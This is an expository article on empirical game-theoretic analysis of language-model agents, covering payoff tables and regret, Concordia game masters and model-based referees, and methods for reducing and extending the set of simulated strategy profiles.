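# Empirical game-theoretic analysis of language-model agents in simulated games

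## Games, payoffs and simulated play

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write down as equations. An analyst simulates the situation many times with different combinations of behaviour, averages each participant's payoff for each combination, and solves the resulting table as a game. Researchers developed the method on auctions, supply chains and financial markets, and have recently applied it to agents built on large language models.

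Firms already delegate pricing, bidding and bargaining to software, as Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, and some of that software now runs on a language model. How well such an agent does depends on whom it deals with. For example, a stubborn bargainer profits from partners who give way but closes few deals with another stubborn bargainer. No single score captures this dependence, and game theory is the usual tool for reasoning about it.

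In many of these studies, a few lines of code compute payoffs from the agents' actions, such as profit from prices and costs. Other simulations take place in ordinary language, for example among workers deciding whether to strike, and nobody can write a formula in advance for what a speech at a strike meeting achieves. A second language model then determines what happened and sometimes how well each agent did. An equilibrium computed from that model's output is an equilibrium of the game the output defines, which may differ from the game the designer intended to simulate.

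### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy specifies what the player does in every situation that can come up, so an entire computer program can count as one strategy. For language-model agents, each strategy is an agent variant, which is a language model together with its prompt, its memory and the code around it. Changing the prompt produces a different strategy, even if the model stays the same. A profile assigns one strategy to every player. The payoff function uᵢ gives each profile a number that measures how well the outcome serves player i, in money, points or whatever else is at stake.

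Player i's payoff is uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where sᵢ is player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy σᵢ, which is a probability distribution over the player's basic, or pure, strategies. Its payoff is the expected value, found by weighting the payoff of each combination of pure strategies by its probability and adding the results. With software agents, a mixture can also describe a population. For example, a 70/30 mixture can represent a market in which 70% of agents are one variant and 30% are another.

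A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much against the others' strategies as any alternative would. If every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, an idea John Nash introduced in 1950. No player can then gain by switching alone, but the outcome may still be poor for everyone, and two players might both gain if they switched together.

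Most profiles are not equilibria, and it helps to know by how much they fail. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the method, define player i's regret in a profile σ as

εᵢ(σ) = [ max over s′ᵢ in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ] − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the set of pure strategies open to player i. In words: take the most the player could earn against these same opponents, and subtract what it earns now. Checking pure strategies is enough, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of pure payoffs and cannot exceed the best of them. The regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and a profile with regret ε goes by the name of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Since averages from simulation are never exact, the size of the regret is usually more informative than a bare yes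 or no.

### Plain and Persuader

Suppose two firms each send an agent to negotiate with the other, and each firm can choose between two variants that run on the same language model. Plain (P) makes and answers offers. Persuader (Q) has extra instructions to argue for its own side at every turn. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that both firms face the same table, so each cell shows only the payoff to the firm whose variant labels the row.

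| Own variant | Other firm uses P | Other firm uses Q |
|---|---|---|
| P (Plain) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Q (Persuader) | 0.55 | 0.40 |

In the notation above, the firm's own variant comes first. A firm's best response is the variant with the highest payoff in the column for the other firm's choice. Against P, a firm earns u(P,P) = 0.60 with P and u(Q,P) = 0.55 with Q. Against Q, it earns u(P,Q) = 0.50 with P and u(Q,Q) = 0.40 with Q. P is the better choice in both cases, so both firms playing P is an equilibrium.

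It is also the only one. Let q be the probability that the other firm uses Persuader. Then P earns 0.60 − 0.10q and Q earns 0.55 − 0.15q. The difference, 0.05 + 0.05q, is positive for every q, so P strictly dominates Q. A firm that plays Q with any positive probability could therefore earn more by always playing P.

Regret measures how far the other profiles are from equilibrium by the most either firm could gain from switching alone. When both firms play Persuader, each earns 0.40 and could earn 0.50 by switching, so the regret is 0.10. When one firm plays each variant, the firm with Persuader could raise its payoff from 0.55 to 0.60 by switching, while the firm with Plain would drop from 0.50 to 0.40, so the regret is 0.05. If both firms choose by tossing a fair coin, each earns 0.5125 on average and could earn 0.55 by always playing Plain, so the regret is 0.0375.

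The two diagonal cells record self-play, in which all players use the same variant, and the other two record cross-play, which mixes variants. Both kinds of run are necessary because either can mislead when read alone. In cross-play Persuader earns 0.55 and Plain earns 0.50, so a league that only matched different variants would rank Persuader first. Yet neither firm would want to use Persuader, because Plain earns more against the same opponent, whether that opponent is Plain (0.60 against 0.55) or Persuader (0.50 against 0.40). Self-play scores (0.60 for Plain and 0.40 for Persuader) happen to favour the right variant here, but they don't measure what a player would gain by switching. If u(Q,P) rose from 0.55 to 0.65, both self-play scores would stay the same, but everyone playing P would have a regret of 0.05 and would no longer be an equilibrium.

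Luo and colleagues studied pairs of pricing agents that had learned by trial and error. Agents that trained together, a setup similar to self-play, tend to sustain high prices with each other. When two agents that had trained separately were paired and neither could adapt during play, their profits could fall below the level of ordinary price competition.

### Estimating a game from a simulator

Textbook games come with their payoffs specified, but in other settings somebody has to supply them. Wellman and colleagues observe that formal specification has proved feasible only for artificial games, such as chess or poker, and for highly stylised versions of real situations. A simulator can represent much more, including agents that differ from one another, long sequences of moves, and information that only some players have. However, it doesn't provide an explicit payoff function, so the analyst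 has to run it to find out the payoffs.

The resulting game model is the empirical game, which some papers call a meta-game. Its strategies are the ways of acting that the analyst chose to simulate, and in the simplest version its payoffs are sample averages, one for each player in each profile. These payoffs form a table to which all the definitions above apply. The game stays small enough to solve because the table records payoffs rather than the turns and messages within each run.

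The survey's worked example is an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. In each round, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. Each strategy bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to the bidder's winnings so far. Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of every distinct strategy profile. When all three bidders used 0.3, each earned 51.5 on average. A bidder who moved alone to 0.5 earned 44.2, and one who moved alone to 0.7 earned 28.9, so everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium of the empirical game. It is the only one, but everyone bidding 0.5 comes very close to being a second. Each bidder earned 36.8 in that profile, and one who moved alone to 0.3 earned 36.9.

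The earliest published use of the method that the survey could identify is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis. Walsh simulated bidding strategies in an auction that determines whether a supply chain forms and who takes part in it, estimated payoffs from the runs, and looked for approximate equilibria among the strategies tried. He then joined an IBM group studying automated pricing and bidding, and in a 2002 paper they were the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. Their games had up to twenty agents and three strategies. Wellman (2006) named the method in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, whose one-sentence abstract presents it as a bridge between game theory and simulation.

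Much of the early work at Michigan, Wellman's university, drew on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games in which research groups entered software traders they had written independently. These tournaments raised the same difficulty as the league above. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) explain in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that each tournament produces results from one particular sequence of agent combinations, and that an agent's success depends on which others took part. They therefore ran extensive simulations of stored agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments in combinations of their own choosing. They found interactions among the 2005 agents that the tournament had not revealed. They also computed a candidate equilibrium among the best known strategies and used it as a stable set of opponents for comparing the 2006 entrants.

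Organisers could also use the method to test the rules. In the first supply-chain tournament, agents bought far more supplies than they needed. A 2006 study estimated a separate empirical game for each of several storage costs to see whether higher costs would stop this. According to the survey, higher costs reduced the buying, but no cost in the reasonable range solved the problem.

### Three gaps between the table and the world

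Strictly speaking, an equilibrium of an empirical game is a property of the game's payoff table. Wellman and colleagues list three ways the table differs from the situation people care about.

The simulator is itself a model. An auction program always awards each good to the highest bidder, but someone has to decide how much the simulated bidders value the goods, and real bidders may value them differently.

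Second, the table covers only some of the strategies that players could use. Regret is a maximum over the available strategies, so adding one can raise an existing profile's regret but never lower it. If a third variant earned 0.70 against Plain, the regret of the profile where everyone plays Plain would rise from zero to 0.10. In the auction, the survey reports that a bidder who switches to 0.4 while the other two stay at 0.3 earns 50.48, less than the 51.5 from staying at 0.3, so the equilibrium holds against that deviation. But 0.3 was the lowest fraction in the set, so the table doesn't show whether a lower bid would do better. Wellman and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in inferring the full game's equilibria from those of a restricted game, and that confidence generally has to come from experiment.

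The third gap is sampling noise. Payoffs vary from run to run, so an average over a finite number of runs only estimates the true value, and a small difference such as 36.9 against 36.8 may be due to chance. This gap is the easiest of the three to reduce, since the error shrinks at a known rate as the number of runs grows.

### Agents and referees made of language models

A language-model agent is a program that hands its decisions to a language model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) writes how the agent acts as π = LLM(f(o)), where o is the text the agent observes and f is code that turns it into a prompt. This code may also add memories, a calculation or a reminder of the agent's goals, and the language model's reply to the prompt yields the action. In the contest the paper describes,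 every entrant used the same language model and wrote only f, so the variants differed in their code and prompts. In the meta-game of *CoopEval* (2026), by contrast, each player's strategy is its choice of language model. In both cases, whoever picks the variant makes the strategic choice, and the agent itself need not calculate its best response. Agents in such simulations may simply continue a pattern set by their described identity and past experience, as *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains.

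The agents also need a world to act in. In Concordia, an open-source simulation library from Google DeepMind, a game master supplies that world. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) borrowed this role from tabletop games like Dungeons and Dragons in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. An agent states in a sentence what it is trying to do, and the game master, a language model with some code around it, determines the outcome and gives the players their observations. Designers can let the model invent outcomes freely or constrain it closely with hard-coded rules. The referee turns the finished run into payoffs, and can be ordinary code, the game master, or a separate model that scores the transcript.

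Using a language model as the referee widens the first of the three gaps. The rule for picking the winner can be read in the auction program's code, but when a model judges whether a speech won over the strikers, the rule is only implicit in how the model responds to a given prompt. That rule may change with the prompt's wording or the next version of the model. Analysts therefore need to distinguish the intended game, whose payoffs follow from the rules or story the designer had in mind, from the refereed game, whose payoffs are those the referee assigns on average. More runs bring the estimated table closer to the refereed game, but they don't reduce the difference between the refereed game and the intended one.

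The errors may also affect some strategies more than others. An auction program processes only the bid, but a language-model referee processes the agent's own words, which are part of the strategy being tested. Persuader differs from Plain in the text it produces. A referee that rewarded forceful argument in itself could add 0.06 to u(Q,P), which alone would make Persuader the better reply to Plain.

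## How a language-model game master produces outcomes and scores

In a Concordia simulation, errors can enter when the game master determines the result of an agent's attempted action and when the referee scores the run. Simulations differ in how much of each step a language model performs.

### One turn at the fruit market

Fruitville, one of the simulated worlds that Smith and colleagues describe, is a town where two to four merchants haggle over fruit. The exchange below is an invented example of such haggling. Nora has a crate of apples that cost her 2 coins. Omar has 10 coins and a customer who will pay 6 for the crate, so any price between 2 and 6 leaves both of them better off. A language-model agent plays each merchant.

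Omar moves first. In the design that Vezhnevets and colleagues set out in 2023, his turn goes like this:

1. The game master's components bring their information up to date. A component is a module that handles one aspect of the world, such as the time, the players' locations or their money. Each component passes on only what the player should know, so Omar's observation includes his own coins but not what Nora paid for the apples.
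2. The program asks Omar's agent for an action and specifies the form of the answer, which can be free text, a choice from a list or a number. Here it asks for free text, and the agent replies that Omar offers Nora three coins for the crate.
3. The program combines this attempt with the components' information in a prompt. The language model works through some intermediate questions and then produces an event statement, which is a sentence in English describing what happened.
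4. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, and the components use it to update the variables they track.
5. Other players receive an observation of the event, unless the game master judges that they didn't notice it.
6. Any component can end the run. If none does, the next player moves.

The event may differ from the attempt. In an example from the 2023 paper, Bob tries to call Alice, and the event is that he called but she didn't respond. Omar's offer could go unheard in a noisy market. If he tried to pay 12 coins, the game master could reject the action and tell him it was invalid.

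Suppose Nora does hear the offer. She answers that the price would be 5 coins for anyone else, but Omar can have the crate for 3 and will owe her a favour. The game master's event statement should then record a sale at 3 coins, which leaves Omar with 7 coins and the apples.

Version 2.0 keeps this cycle but reorganises the program around it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025), clocks became optional, game masters became "entities" like the players, and a separate engine now structures their interaction. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe two basic calls the engine makes to an entity, one to observe and one to act. When an entity acts, any number of components contribute text and exactly one turns it into an action. A designer can swap a game master's components just like a player's, so changing the rules of the world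 is now as easy as changing an agent.

### What code does and what the model does

Time is the easiest part to leave to code. In the 2023 design, a setting determines whether the clock advances after each player's move or only once everyone has moved. Code can also determine the order of play, and players originally moved in random order within each step. In the newer engines, players can take turns, act all at once (as when traders submit orders to a market), or act whenever they like (as on social media). If they take turns, the designer can set the order in advance or let the game master generate it. Letting the game master generate the order gives the model some influence over payoffs even when code computes them, because the order can determine who makes the last offer before the market closes, which is valuable in bargaining.

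Concordia keeps money, goods and votes as "grounded variables" in ordinary Python code, so the program can block a payment that exceeds what a player owns. But simple code can't tell from a sentence that Nora has sold her apples. When actions come in free text, a language model usually has to convert the event into numbers first, and the program will store those numbers even if they are wrong. Other processes can run without a language model. For example, the fish stock in a simulated fishery could follow a differential equation, as long as a component can report the stock's current state in words.

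Multiple-choice actions remove the need to interpret what a player is attempting, but if a model narrates the consequences, its account may still not make sense. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) used both multiple-choice actions and model narration in 200 Concordia simulations. Each had two characters with different knowledge of the situation. One made a remark with more than one possible meaning, such as asking whether the other could open a window with a broken handle, and the listener's agent chose one of four actions. The game master then wrote an event statement, and another component determined whether the action affected the speaker. Lombardi and Lenci report that the model, GPT-4o mini, struggled to generate coherent effects. They used it in November 2024, and much stronger models now exist.

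Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish users who want to compare agents, users who want a good story and users who want a realistic model of some process. They argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. For example, a game master that resolves events to make the most satisfying story may undermine physical consistency. If a researcher reused that game master to fill a payoff table, an agent could score higher for being interesting to read about.

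AI Dungeon, which the 2025 paper cites as a similar system, also uses a language model as the umpire. Players type whatever they want to do, and the model generates the world, the characters and the situations in response. These stories have no payoffs, so anyone comparing agents in them would have to add a way of scoring the agents.

### Three sources of payoff

Concordia's agents don't need a numerical reward to act, so the designer has to decide separately where the payoffs come from. In the three main approaches, code computes payoffs from discrete choices, code computes them from facts a model has extracted from text, or a model assigns a number directly. The table applies each approach to Omar and Nora's sale. The ratings in the last row are invented.

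| Source of payoff | What the referee receives | Nora | Omar | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code applied to choices | Price of 3, accepted | 1 | 3 | Bugs, or wrong information given to a player before the choice |
| Code applied to extracted facts | "3 coins paid, 1 crate delivered" | 1 | 3 | The event statement, or the extraction of facts from it |
| Number assigned by a model | The whole transcript | 7 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | The event statement, or the judgement itself |

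**Code applied to choices.** After the conversation, the program asks Omar to pick a price from a list and asks Nora to accept or reject it. Omar picks 3 and Nora accepts. The code then applies a rule that anyone can check by reading it. It awards Nora 3 − 2 = 1 and Omar 6 − 3 = 3, and would have awarded both 0 if she had refused.

Ordinary bugs are still possible. Concordia's *Changelog* (2024) mentions a payoff component that crashed if the text of a player's action contained a colon followed by a space, and another bug that hid outcomes from some players on certain steps. The second bug is easier to miss, because every payoff can be correct even though the players aren't playing the intended game. For example, a player who never learns that a partner cheated in one round cannot retaliate in the next. A game master that narrates the conversation can also misinform players. If it told Nora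 that Omar had offered 5, she might accept a price of 3 by mistake, and the code would correctly score a deal she didn't mean to make.

**Code applied to extracted facts.** A model extracts the number of coins and crates that changed hands from the event statement, and code computes the profits from those numbers, instead of the model being prompted for a final choice. Nora mentioned five before she agreed to three. If the model extracts a price of 5, Nora's payoff is 3 and Omar's is 1, the reverse of the correct payoffs. Checking that the total number of coins stayed the same wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it adds as much to Nora's payoff as it subtracts from Omar's.

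That check would catch coins that appear from nowhere, and code can do something similar for goods. The *Changelog* lists an optional setting that stops the inventory component from increasing the number of items a player holds. This suits a world where people only use things up, but not a market, where a buyer's stock has to grow. The developers also revised the prompt for calculating inventories, changed the game master's prompt to make it equivocate less often, and tried to stop it from inventing direct quotes. An event statement that Nora "seemed inclined to accept" would leave no definite fact to extract, and an invented quote could attribute a price to her that she never named. These entries are evidence that the developers ran into such problems, but they don't record how often.

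Even an occasional misreading changes the game. If the model outputs 5 instead of 3 in one run out of ten, Nora's average payoff from this deal is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and Omar's is 2.8, instead of the intended 1 and 3. If the misreading happens only when the seller mentions a higher price first, a seller variant that always does so would earn 0.2 more on average than an otherwise identical variant that closes the same deals, although its buyers never pay an extra coin.

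**A model assigns the score.** It reads the transcript and rates how well each merchant did. Of the three methods as set up here, only this one gives Nora any credit for the favour Omar owes her. Leaving out the favour matters because, according to Smith and colleagues, merchants in Fruitville have to balance their own profit against long-term relationships. If the designer wanted goodwill to count, the rating might match the intended game better than the exact profits do.

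But no rule states how much a favour is worth, and the same transcript may get a different rating the next time. Averages and mixed strategies also make sense only if a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8. Coins meet this condition if the merchants care only about expected profit. A model's ratings might not meet it, even if they always rate the better outcome higher.

Simulations often mix these sources. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024), six characters trade materials, houses and building skills in Concordia. A component tracks their inventories, houses, votes and taxes, but the game master sets each character's tax, with the aim of raising either productivity or equality. That aim seemed to affect which tax system led the characters to build more houses. They built more under a system in which the game master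 also chose how to invest the tax revenue when the aim was equality, and more under one in which each character directed its own taxes when the aim was productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation.

A short description of the scoring can also hide such a mixture. Smith and colleagues write that each environment in the 2024 Concordia Contest used a reward model, based on a language model, to score agents on the outcomes the game master generated. They used Concordia 1.8.9. According to the *Changelog*, the library by then also had components that computed payoffs for coordination games and from Schelling diagrams, which show how a player's payoffs for cooperating and for not cooperating depend on how many others cooperate. An analyst has to read an environment's code to find out how much a model's judgement affects a particular payoff.

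### A stochastic game without rewards

A stochastic game moves through a series of states, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. Smith and colleagues define a simulated world, which they call a substrate, as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards:

E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩, with p: S × A → Δ(S × O)

Here S is the set of states, and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. Each element of O lists one observation per player, and each element of A lists one action per player. The transition function p gives the probability of each possible next state and set of observations, given the current state and the players' actions. The game is partially observable because each player receives only its own observation. If players take turns, those who are waiting can have "wait" as their only action.

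In the fruit market, the state includes the tracked variables and everything in the game master's memory. The whole memory has to be part of the state because p depends on nothing else about the past, and an early event may return to the prompt much later. For a single turn, the equations in the 2023 paper by Vezhnevets and colleagues amount to a transition function of roughly this form:

p(s′, o | s, a) = Σₑ M(e | f(s), a) × U(s′ | s, e) × V(o | s′)

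The code f turns the state s into a prompt. M is the probability that the language model writes event statement e, given this prompt and the attempted action a. U updates the state, and V produces the observations. The sum runs over every event statement the model could write. Chess has no counterpart to M because its rules determine the next position. In Concordia, a language model determines M, and U and V may depend on one too. Nobody can list all possible event statements or write down their probabilities, so researchers learn about p by running the simulation.

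"Without rewards" means that nothing in E determines who did well. To get a game with payoffs, the analyst adds a referee Rᵢ for each player i, which assigns a number to a finished run τ. If the players use agent variants π₁, …, πₙ, then player i's payoff in the refereed game is

uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[Rᵢ(τ)]

where E[ ] now denotes an average over all the randomness in the agents, in p and in the referee. This separation has a practical use. If only the scoring changes, researchers can rescore the transcripts they already have, provided the agents never saw their scores during the run. If p changes, they need new runs, because a different event in the first round could have led the agents to say something different in the second.

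p changes when a new version of the language model replaces the old one, even if the story, the prompts and the rest of the code stay the same. The same is true of a referee that uses a model. Suppose a new version misreads Nora's price in 2% of runs instead of 10%. Her average payoff falls from 1.2 to 1.04, although neither merchant has changed its behaviour. A table that pooled runs from before and after the update would contain payoffs that belong to neither game. If the same model also runs the agents, a change in payoffs is even harder to interpret, because an update alters both the strategies and the rules. Testing the old agents with the new game master, and the new agents with the old one, would help to separate the two effects.

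The surrounding software also changes. In October 2024, Concordia's developers altered how one component retrieves memories and warned in the *Changelog* that this might change the behaviour of the many agents that used it. Version 2.4.0 removed a memory component from the library's basic agent because it did little good and could cause confusion, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026).

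Researchers can deal with this by publishing the exact code behind their results. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) links to a frozen copy of Concordia 2.4.0 that includes two small changes to the game master. Smith and colleagues note that replicating their results also requires the same language model. A company can update or withdraw a model that runs on its servers, but Smith and colleagues used Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

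## From agent variants to a payoff table

A payoff table starts with a list of the agent variants to compare. Each variant is a whole policy π = LLM(f(o)), so the list has to specify the language model, its settings, and everything that f puts into the prompt.

### What makes a variant one strategy

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in a game with a simple f. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. In every round, f produces text containing the rules, all past contributions and a request for the next one. The text omits the running total, so an agent that needs it has to add up the contributions.

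Small changes to f had large effects on some models. The original prompt contained two phrases hinting at an equal split of the target. Removing them raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution per game from 18.4 to 34.7 units, but changed the averages of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna by less than 1 unit each. Rephrasing the prompt while keeping the hint and all the rules lowered Grok 4.20's average from 35.1 to 20.6. A table should therefore list Grok 4.20 separately for each wording.

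The language of the prompt can also matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) covers the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With GPT-4o and Mistral, pairs of agents with cooperative personalities strongly favoured defection when prompted in Vietnamese.

Whether a persona belongs to the strategy depends on who chooses it. If a firm can tell its negotiating agent to be stern, sternness is part of the variant. If the simulation gives each player a random backstory, the backstory is part of the game, like a hand of cards, and reaches the agent through o. Similarly, in the auction that Wellman and colleagues use as their example, each bidder receives a random valuation of the goods, and a strategy is a rule for turning any valuation into bids. A variant's payoff is therefore an average over all the backstories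 it might receive.

A variant also has to stay the same across all runs. *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Cassell, 2014) describes a database for simulated games that combines runs only if they share the same simulator program, settings and division of players into roles. For language-model agents, the settings include the exact model version and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An agent with a positive temperature may act differently in every run and still be a single strategy, because the probabilities stay the same. Changing the temperature changes those probabilities, though not always by much. When Huynh and colleagues set it to zero, no model's average contribution moved by more than 0.3 units.

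An agent should start every run with its memory in the same state. If it remembers earlier runs, it may play its fiftieth differently from its first, and its average payoff then depends on which agents it met before. To study learning across encounters, the analyst should treat the whole sequence of encounters as one run.

If a provider updates the model between runs, the payoff table can reverse the ranking of two variants. In the negotiation game, for example, an analyst might run Plain against Plain in May and Persuader against Plain in June, after the provider has released a version that earns 0.08 more in every pairing. The table would then show 0.60 for Plain and 0.63 for Persuader. Persuader would look like the better reply to Plain, although it earns 0.05 less than Plain when both use the same version.

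Using a dated model version, if the provider offers one, prevents the model from being updated partway through the experiment. Otherwise the analyst can run the profiles in random order, so that an update affects all of them about equally, and repeat some of the early ones at the end. If the repeats clearly differ from the original runs, the old and new runs belong in separate tables.

### Filling the table

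For each profile, the analyst averages each variant's payoffs over all runs and all players who used that variant. In a six-player game with four Plain agents and two Persuaders, this gives one number for Plain and one for Persuader. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how much payoffs vary and how small a difference the analyst needs to detect.

Averaging over players in this way assumes that the game is symmetric. A player's payoff then depends on its own variant and on how many others use each variant, but not on which players they are. The table can therefore list counts. These are four of the ten rows for the three-bidder auction, where a strategy is the fraction of a good's value that the bidder offers:

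| Bidders using 0.3 | Using 0.5 | Using 0.7 | Payoff with 0.3 | With 0.5 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 36.8 | – |

In the second row, for example, the two bidders using 0.3 earn 44.7 each and the one using 0.5 earns 44.2.

A language-model simulation can be asymmetric even when every player has the same rules. The game master may always address the same player first, or treat a player called Nora differently from one called Omar. Randomly assigning variants to seats in every run makes the game symmetric on average. Huynh and colleagues instead gave each model a block of seats that stayed fixed within a condition and alternated across conditions. They acknowledge that this design confounds the mix of models with their positions, although each model occupied every seat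 equally often overall.

### Buyers and sellers, bosses and workers

Buyers and sellers have different aims and different moves, so we can't average a buyer's payoff with a seller's. In a role-symmetric game, players are interchangeable only within a role, and each role has its own list of variants. Similarly, in their work on pricing agents, Luo and colleagues used one set of strategies for both firms when the firms had the same costs and quality. When the firms differed, each needed its own set because their agents had trained under different conditions.

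A designer can also assign roles at random and average the payoffs, but this hides how each variant does in each role. Suppose variant A earns 0.7 as a boss and 0.3 as a worker, while B earns 0.5 in either role, whatever the other player uses. Both average 0.5, so they look equally good under random roles. Separate payoffs for each role show that A is the better boss and B the better worker. The averaged table suits a user who must pick an agent before learning the role. Even that user could do better with a third variant that checks its role and acts like A as a boss and like B as a worker, since it would average 0.6.

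### How fast the table grows

With n interchangeable players and k variants, the number of distinct profiles is

C(n + k − 1, n) = (n + k − 1)! / [n! (k − 1)!]

We can write a profile of interchangeable players as a row of n stars, one per player, with k − 1 bars separating one variant's players from the next. For six players and five variants, the row has ten positions, and choosing which six hold stars determines the profile, so there are C(10, 6) = 210 profiles. If the players were not interchangeable, each would have five options and there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles.

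At 20 runs each, 210 profiles take 4,200 runs. In a game like Huynh and colleagues', with one model call per player per round, a run takes 60 calls, so the whole table would take 252,000 calls, plus any that a game master makes.

The number of profiles in a game with roles is the product of the counts for each role. Three buyers and three sellers with five variants per role give 35 × 35 = 1,225 profiles. The number also grows quickly with more variants, and six players with ten variants have 5,005 profiles. Symmetry saves the most when there are many players and few strategies. Cassell gives the example of a market with 100 participants and three strategies each, which has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ profiles if every participant is distinct and 5,151 if they are interchangeable.

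Huynh and colleagues ran only 55 of the 210 profiles in their game. Five were self-play, and the other 50 covered the five ways of dividing six seats between two models, for each of the ten pairs. This is enough to check whether six copies of one model form an equilibrium, because if a single player switches, the profile contains only two models. Checking a mixture of two models would also require profiles that include a third.

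### Running fewer profiles

**Profiles needed to test an equilibrium.** Computing a profile's regret requires payoffs only for that profile and those that one player can reach by switching variants. With six players and five variants, testing whether everyone using A is an equilibrium takes five profiles: all A, and one with each of the other four variants in a single seat. Testing a mixture of A and B takes more, because the six players can split between A and B in seven ways. Each of the other three variants adds six profiles, in which one player uses that variant and the other five divide between A and B. The total is 7 + 3 × 6 = 25 profiles, far fewer than the 210 in the full game.

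The analyst also needs a way to find candidate profiles. Minimum-regret-first search, which Wellman and colleagues describe for profiles without mixing, records the largest gain from switching found so far for each profile. At each step, it takes the profile with the smallest such gain and simulates an untried switch from it. According to the survey, this typically finds and confirms a low-regret profile after exploring a small fraction of the table. Cassell adapted the search to request several profiles at once, which is useful when simulations can run in parallel.

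Confirming one equilibrium doesn't rule out others, and a single missing profile can prevent an equilibrium from being found. In an example from the survey, three players choose among A, B and C, and only the profile with one of each is missing. Everyone playing A is an equilibrium if C is unavailable, but C is the best reply to it. Likewise, A is the best reply to everyone playing B, and B is the best reply to everyone playing C. The actual equilibrium mixes all three strategies, so finding it requires the missing profile's payoffs.

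**Reducing the number of players.** An analyst can also approximate a large game with a smaller one. In hierarchical reduction, each of the p players in the small game controls n/p of the n players in the full one. If six players become two, the analyst runs only self-play and three-against-three profiles. These don't show what happens when one player switches, which is what regret measures. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 runs, an effect the three-against-three profile couldn't have revealed.

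Deviation-preserving reduction avoids the problem. Each reduced player controls one player in the full game and treats the other reduced players as groups:

u⁽ᵖ⁾(s; t₁, …, tₚ₋₁) = u(s; (n − 1)/(p − 1) copies of each tⱼ)

Here s is the player's own strategy and the t's are the strategies of the other reduced players. If six players are reduced to two, the player's own variant faces five copies of one variant, which may be the same as its own. With five variants there are 25 such profiles, and they give the exact regret, apart from sampling error, of any profile in which everyone uses the same variant. The saving grows with the number of players. Sixteen players and five variants have 4,845 profiles, but a reduction to four players needs only 175.

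This approximation can fail when agents play mixed strategies. If each of five opponents chooses A or B by tossing a fair coin, all five make the same choice only one time in 16, but the two-player reduction assumes they always do. The error can be large in a game with a threshold, where an even split may lead to a very different outcome from all A or all B. Wellman and colleagues warn that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, but report that the method has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games. One study used it for financial markets with up to 216 agents and found that the regret it caused was small compared with the models' inherent variability. An analyst can also test the reduced game's solution by running the full game.

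**Predicting the missing payoffs.** Regression fits a function to the payoffs of the profiles already simulated and uses it to predict the rest. The survey's simplest illustration adds a bid fraction of 0.4 to the auction by averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5. For a bidder who moves alone from 0.3 to 0.4, this predicts a loss of 3.65, but the simulated loss is 1.02. The prediction has the right sign but overstates the loss, so the equilibrium looks much more secure than it is.

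Prompts don't lie on a numerical scale, so an analyst can't average "stern" and "friendly" to predict how a third tone will do. The number of players using each prompt does, so payoffs for one, three and five stern agents might help to predict those for two and four, although this is risky if payoffs jump at a threshold. Jordan and Wellman used a related technique in 2009, testing on held-out data whether two strategies were similar enough to pool. An analyst could use the same test to check whether two wordings of a prompt need separate rows.

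### Searching for new variants

These methods all start from a fixed list of variants. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend the list by searching for new variants that would upset its current equilibrium. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace the method to an algorithm from 2003 called double oracle. The standard version repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the current variants and fill in the table.
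2. Compute an equilibrium σ of the table.
3. Search for a new variant that earns as much as possible against opponents who play σ.
4. Add it to the list and start again, or stop if the search finds no improvement.

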